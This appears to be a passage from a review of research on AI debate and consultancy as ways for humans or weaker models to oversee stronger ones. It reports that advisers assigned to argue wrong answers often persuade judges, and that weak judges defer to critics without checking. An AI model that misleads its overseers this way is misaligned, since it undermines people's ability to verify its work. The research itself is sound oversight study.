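In the first experiment, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. After the conversation with the adviser, average confidence rose from 21 to 76 on a 0–100 scale, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. If 0 means a pure guess between the two options, as the researchers assume when they calculate how often people would switch by chance, confidence rose from about 60% to 88%, and overconfidence grew from about 10 points to about 41. Accuracy had little chance to rise because the adviser was wrong about half the time by design. But students followed it at least as often when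 it was wrong (82%) as when it was right (76%), so the conversations did not help them distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice.

People did better on subjects they knew something about. In students' first conversation, about a question they had felt sure of, 84% of those who disagreed with the adviser changed their minds when it was right, and 57% did when it was wrong. Similarly, when the consultant disagreed with the COVID-19 judges, it persuaded them 75% of the time when it was right and 51% when it was wrong. Unfamiliarity probably explains why a single adviser so easily misled people on the subjects that Carro and colleagues chose.

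Some students without feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as making more errors than the always-right one, but followed both equally often. Like the readers of one-sided legal arguments, they made too little use of what they knew. Jones and colleagues did not add an opposing adviser, so their experiments can't show whether one would have protected people.

### When the judge is a weaker model

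Elasky and colleagues avoided the problem of assigned wrong answers by having a model solve a task and argue for its own solution. In debates, a second copy of the model acted as a critic, stating whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

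| Model that answers and criticises | Judge | Problems | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

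For the first three pairs, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7 to 10 points, and the judge rejected about as many right ones as before. So an opposing adviser can help even when the first adviser chooses its own answer. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange. On the programming tasks, debate still did better than consultancy even when a second consultant was added, which suggests that the judges needed an independent check more than additional supporting arguments.

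Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's objections. Neither condition held for the last two pairs. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. The critic's opinion seems to have replaced the judge's own checking. However, debate helped the three most capable pairs, so with only five pairs the researchers can't separate the effect of these two conditions from that of general ability.

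Carro and colleagues had less success with AI judges, though their paper's title is too sweeping. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, made no significant difference to four other large models, and lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after debate and from 84% to 77% after consultancy, but only the fall after consultancy was significant. Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, found debate better than consultancy for every AI judge they tested.

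Part of the conflict comes from what debate is compared with. Debate can beat consultancy because consultancy makes judges less accurate, even if debate makes them no more accurate than they would be with no advice. The judges' knowledge also differed. Most of the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested already knew most of the answers, so a debate gave them little new information and a persuasive case for the wrong side. The people in the same study started near or below chance and had more to learn. The AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments couldn't see the passage, so they couldn't know the answers in advance, and debate helped them.

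The kind of problem probably also matters. A judge can work through a program's code to test a critic's claim that it fails on a certain input, but has no similar way to check a disputed historical fact without web access. The critic could also agree with a correct solution, whereas in Carro and colleagues' debates, one adviser always had to defend a falsehood. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give the same judges and advisers both checkable and uncheckable questions, with and without assigned sides.
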